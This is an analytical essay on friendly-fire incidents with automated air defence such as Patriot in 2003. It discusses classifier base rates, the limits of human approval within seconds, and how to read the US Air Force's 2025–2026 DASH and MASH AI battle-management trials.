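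The attack on the frigate USS Stark is the best argument against this lesson. In May 1987 the crew observed an Iraqi F-1 jet for an hour, and the captain decided not to engage it. The jet hit the ship with two Exocet missiles and killed 37 sailors. The United States then gave its captains in the Gulf much more latitude to fire, and 14 months later Vincennes shot down the airliner.

However, the Stark's crew knew the jet was Iraqi. The captain misjudged what its pilot would do, so a rule about unidentified aircraft would probably not have changed his decision. The case shows why a ship that one missile can cripple may have to act on weak evidence. A commander can set a low threshold for firing in that situation and still require the software to report uncertain identifications as "unknown". The rules of engagement then set the default response, which lawyers and senior officers can see and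 change.

### A machine is safer holding fire than recommending it

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes a proposal by Larry Lewis, who wrote a 2019 report on the subject for the Center for Naval Analyses. Lewis wants armed forces to let machines take more of the risk. When only a drone is at risk, it can use "tactical patience" and move closer to see whether a threat exists, whereas a crew might fire in self-defence.

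A stricter version would let software block a shot but never propose one. This fits the Office of Technology Assessment's view that an imperfect device can serve as a last check but not replace other procedures. With 4,000 friends per enemy, a classifier that correctly identifies 99 percent of friends and 99 percent of enemies would propose about 40 friends as targets for every enemy. If its errors were independent of the crew's, the same classifier used only to block shots would stop 99 percent of the crew's shots at friends and 1 percent of their shots at enemies.

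Crews may become careless once they expect the software to catch their errors, but in a hypothetical example they would have to become very careless to cancel the benefit. Suppose a crew would fire at 16 friends in 100 without the software, and the software blocks only 80 percent of such shots. The crew would have to try to fire at 80 friends in 100 for as many shots to get through as before.

The more serious objection is that the classifier can block shots at real enemies. Such an error can kill the people the battery is defending, and an enemy who learns to look friendly to the classifier can use it to avoid being shot at. Hawley accepts that crews need a high level of automation against a mass missile attack.

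The usual reply is to make exceptions for missiles and restrict the machine against everything else. The Army has done this with Patriot. According to the manual that Brookings quotes, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, "to reduce the risk of fratricide". They may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically use automatic. But a jet mislabelled as an anti-radiation missile, as the Tornado was, would still be among the targets that crews typically engage automatically. An exception for anti-radiation missiles needs much stronger evidence that the target is one, or a delay long enough for a jet to turn towards its runway.

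### Approval within seconds is not an independent check

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems. In automatic mode, several short-range ones, including the Goalkeeper gun and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. Estimates for Russia's longer-range S-400 are nine to ten seconds. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate in that time. They argue that meaningful control requires operators to understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, to know what is happening around them, and to be able to question a target the machine has chosen.

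Patriot has long operated under a requirement for "positive human control", but Hawley says that nobody has clearly defined it and that, in his experience, a "warm body" at the console is enough to satisfy it. Lewis reports that the operator who approved the engagement of the F/A-18 in 2003 did so "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". Hawley instead describes the launch as unintended, but in both accounts nobody checked the track properly.

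A gun that defends a ship against a missile seconds away would be useless if it waited for a person to deliberate, so a person makes the real decision earlier, when switching the gun on and setting its limits. Commanders should put their effort into those limits and stop counting the person at the button as a safeguard.

Kahn and colleagues raise a different objection, that trained people may not defer to machines as readily as critics fear. They showed ten pictures of aircraft to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 university-educated members of the public, all aged 18 to 26. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft was friendly. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answers.

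Cadets changed 14 percent of their answers, compared with 23 percent among the public. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change an answer if the adviser was described as extensively tested, and they treated AI and human advisers much alike. Kahn and colleagues concluded that the cadets' trust was better calibrated.

Some of the gap has a simpler explanation. In practice rounds the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to keep their answer. The advisers described as well tested were also right no more often than the others, so the cadets were responding to a description that carried no information. In the easier rounds participants could compare the advice with the picture, whereas a Patriot crew in 2003 had a symbol from the same computer that was advising them to fire,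 so it was not an independent check. The study is decent evidence that trained people use a check when they have one, which supports the lesson.

Counting refusals won't show whether operators are checking the recommendations. An operator who refuses one recommendation in 50 at random stops 2 percent of the wrong ones and 2 percent of the right ones. Trainers can learn more by including wrong recommendations in exercises and comparing how often operators refuse wrong and right ones. Hawley asks for training on "tough cases" for similar reasons, and Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), by the defence analyst Branko Ruzic, proposes exercises in which an AI gives plausible but flawed advice.

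### Accuracy on one mix of targets does not hold for another

Patriot batteries went to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks but operated among large numbers of friendly aircraft. Such a change in the mix of friends and enemies can affect a classifier without changing its headline accuracy, so the effect is easy to miss. The classifier below recognises 99 percent of friends and 99 percent of enemies.

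| Friends per enemy | Overall accuracy | Chance that an "enemy" label is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 9 | 99% | 92% |
| 99 | 99% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 99% | 2.4% |

A statistician could object that this is easy to correct. When friends and enemies are equally common, the odds that an "enemy" label is correct are 99 to 1. With 4,000 friends per enemy, the software divides those odds by 4,000, which gives about 1 to 40, and reports that the label is almost certainly wrong.

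The correction works only if someone knows the current ratio, which planners in 2003 badly misjudged and which can change within an hour. It also assumes that the error rates stay the same, but they often depend on which friends are flying. Suppose the classifier mislabels one cruising friendly jet in 1,000 but one descending friendly jet in ten. It will mislabel about 1 percent of friendly jets in a test where a tenth are descending, and 8 percent next to an airfield where four-fifths are.

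Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research quoted by Brookings, argues that battlefields always vary more than the data on which engineers build and verify a system. To address this, Ruzic would make approval depend on tests that include allied equipment of every kind, captured vehicles, failing sensors and lost communications. He concedes that such data are expensive and slow to collect, and expects programme managers to complain that testing will slow them down. He replies that a single shootdown of an ally would halt operations for longer. The 2003 war gives this prediction some support, because midway through the campaign the Air Force withdrew the Patriot crews' authority to fire.

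### Operators need to know when identification has degraded

Gettysburg's watch did not know the ship's IFF had been failing. The Tornado's crew probably had no warning that their transponder had failed, and nobody controlling the B-1B knew its pod could not detect strobes. An operator who knew any of these facts would have read the same display differently.

Ruzic wants AI displays to show when each sensor last updated, which allies are contributing data and which signatures nobody has verified. He also wants a range around each confidence score, such as 92 percent with a calibration error of 15 points either way, though the top of that range would be an impossible 107 percent. He would also decide beforehand who may switch the AI off and how units carry on without it.

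More warnings can make things worse. Hawley points out that automated systems already give operators more indications to monitor, and a warship at war always has something broken. In Bryant and Smith's simulation, telling people that their map was 10 seconds old did not stop them from shooting more friends. Some faults are unknown to everyone, so nobody can warn operators about them.

The software can deal with part of this without another light by keeping a running count of how many aircraft already known to be friendly have answered. If six of the last 20 failed to reply, the failure rate is about 30 percent, though with so few aircraft it could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 50 percent. The software would then stop treating silence as strong evidence, whatever the cause of the fault. The count would have detected a widespread IFF failure like Gettysburg's. It would have missed the Tornado's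 failure, which affected one aircraft. It would also have missed a pod's inability to detect strobes, unless someone had first tested the pod on a friendly strobe.

### Where the precedent fails

Hawley suspects that promoters of newer automation think "We're better now, and that old stuff doesn't apply". He argues that the lessons about people still apply. He has some standing to say so, because a member of the Army's investigating team told him that his 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in 2003. He says specialists like him can predict the kinds of mistakes people will make with automation, but not when or how often.

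A machine's mistakes are harder to predict when it learns from examples. Engineers wrote Patriot's classification rules, so investigators could read them and see that they were too broad for the missiles Iraq had. Nobody can read a trained network's weights that way. Engineers can retrain a network with more examples, but retraining may change answers that used to be right, so they have to test everything again.

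Ruzic gives the example of a Soviet-designed T-72 tank in allied service. A model that has seen T-72s only as enemies might call it hostile with 89 percent confidence. He adds that every unit running the model would repeat the mistake, whereas the 2003 failure was in a single battery. This overstates the contrast, because two Patriot batteries reported the same nonexistent missile near Karbala. But copies of one model, given the same data, will make the same mistakes, so their agreement is even weaker evidence than the two batteries' was.

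Civilians are a larger gap in the precedent. They can't share a military IFF key, so a family in a car can't answer an IFF signal. An outline or a radar echo also doesn't show whether a person belongs to an armed group. Kahn and colleagues discuss Lavender, an Israeli system for searching databases of suspected combatants in Gaza. Early reports claimed that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the most important decision was where to set that threshold. Friendly-fire cases offer little guidance on setting one for people who can't prove they are harmless.

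Armed forces also investigate the deaths of their own more thoroughly than the deaths of others. After the 2001 bombing at Showali Kowt, the number of American dead was certain, but the number of Afghan dead remained in dispute. Six of the eight incidents in the first table were attacks on friendly forces. The other two killed 466 people on airliners and were too conspicuous to overlook. The table includes no attacks on cars or houses.

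This bias would carry over into any AI trained or tested on the records. Suppose a force wrongly attacks 20 friends and 100 civilians, and establishes the truth in 80 percent of the friendly cases and 10 percent of the civilian ones. Its records will show 16 friends and 10 civilians. Engineers who use them to decide which mistakes to reduce will start with attacks on friends, even though the force wrongly attacked five times as many civilians.

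Newer models may be better at using context than the precedent suggests. Patriot's computer classified a track mainly by how it flew. A model given schedules, radio logs and messages might have connected the Black Hawks' take-off from Zakhu with the two slow contacts the F-15s reported, or taken into account that Gettysburg's jets were due back.

Context can also mislead. The F-15 pilots took the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters partly because of the day's flight schedule, and a model given the same schedule could make the same mistake. Because the model would merge the schedule, radar and radio traffic into one answer, the crew would also have fewer separate sources to check that answer against.

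### AI in air battle management, 2025 and 2026

The most relevant public trials are the US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), held in Las Vegas. Software teams get about two weeks to build AI tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. MASH, a larger version held in May 2026, linked several tools.

| Trial | Task | With AI tools | People without them |
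|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, June 2025 | Decide which responses are possible, permissible and desirable | Average decision time cut sevenfold | The baseline |
| DASH 2, 2025 | Plan strikes with given aircraft and weapons | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | 3 plans in about 16 minutes |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan sequences of actions, such as long-range attacks or moving aircraft to other bases | Under a minute, with 97% of the best tool's plans valid | About 19 minutes, with 48% of plans valid |
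| MASH, May 2026 | Identify and categorise contacts, match forces to them, and plan | Five or six taskings | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes |

The figures for the first trial come from Aerospace America, and the Air Force said at the time that the tools had made no more mistakes than people. Accounts of the second trial differ. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* says the software's accuracy was on par with people's, and that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. He said a person would have to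 check the plans for the foreseeable future.

People would struggle to check every plan the software generates. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, 90 of every 300 would not be. A planner who needed one minute per plan would take five hours to check all 300. In practice, people would look at only the few plans the software ranked highest, so its ranking would affect the choice of plan more than their approval would.

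The most impressive figure is the 97 percent in the third trial. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force public affairs article, reports it as the score of the best tool from seven teams and compares it with typical human performance. The best of several scores tends to overstate that tool's accuracy. If all seven tools were right 90 percent of the time, and the evaluators scored each on 30 plans, the best would score about 97 percent on average through luck. Even 90 percent would be far above the human figure of 48. Breaking Defense (2026) likewise reported only that at least one of the tools had made fewer errors than people.

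Weather was also largely missing from the third trial because the simulation could not fully include it, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The tools therefore had little chance to repeat the kind of error the general described in the second trial. Operators' trust in the tools rose during the event. One lieutenant, initially sceptical, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Treating an output that way is reasonable for a draft plan but would be dangerous for a hostile label.

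MASH came closer to combat identification because its tools also identified and categorised contacts. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) quotes the captain whose team completed five or six taskings in the time of one, but it reports no error rates, and the analysis was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a further DASH experiment, reported in September 2026, in which the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. Researchers observed that a well-designed tool could free up operators' attention, but they published no accuracy figures.

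These tools may identify contacts well, but their speed and the quality of their plans are weak evidence that they do. A scenario that tested identification would contain thousands of friendly flights and a handful of enemies, with some transponders broken and some flights missing from the schedule. The test would measure how often the tool labeled a friendly aircraft hostile and how often the operators caught the mistake.
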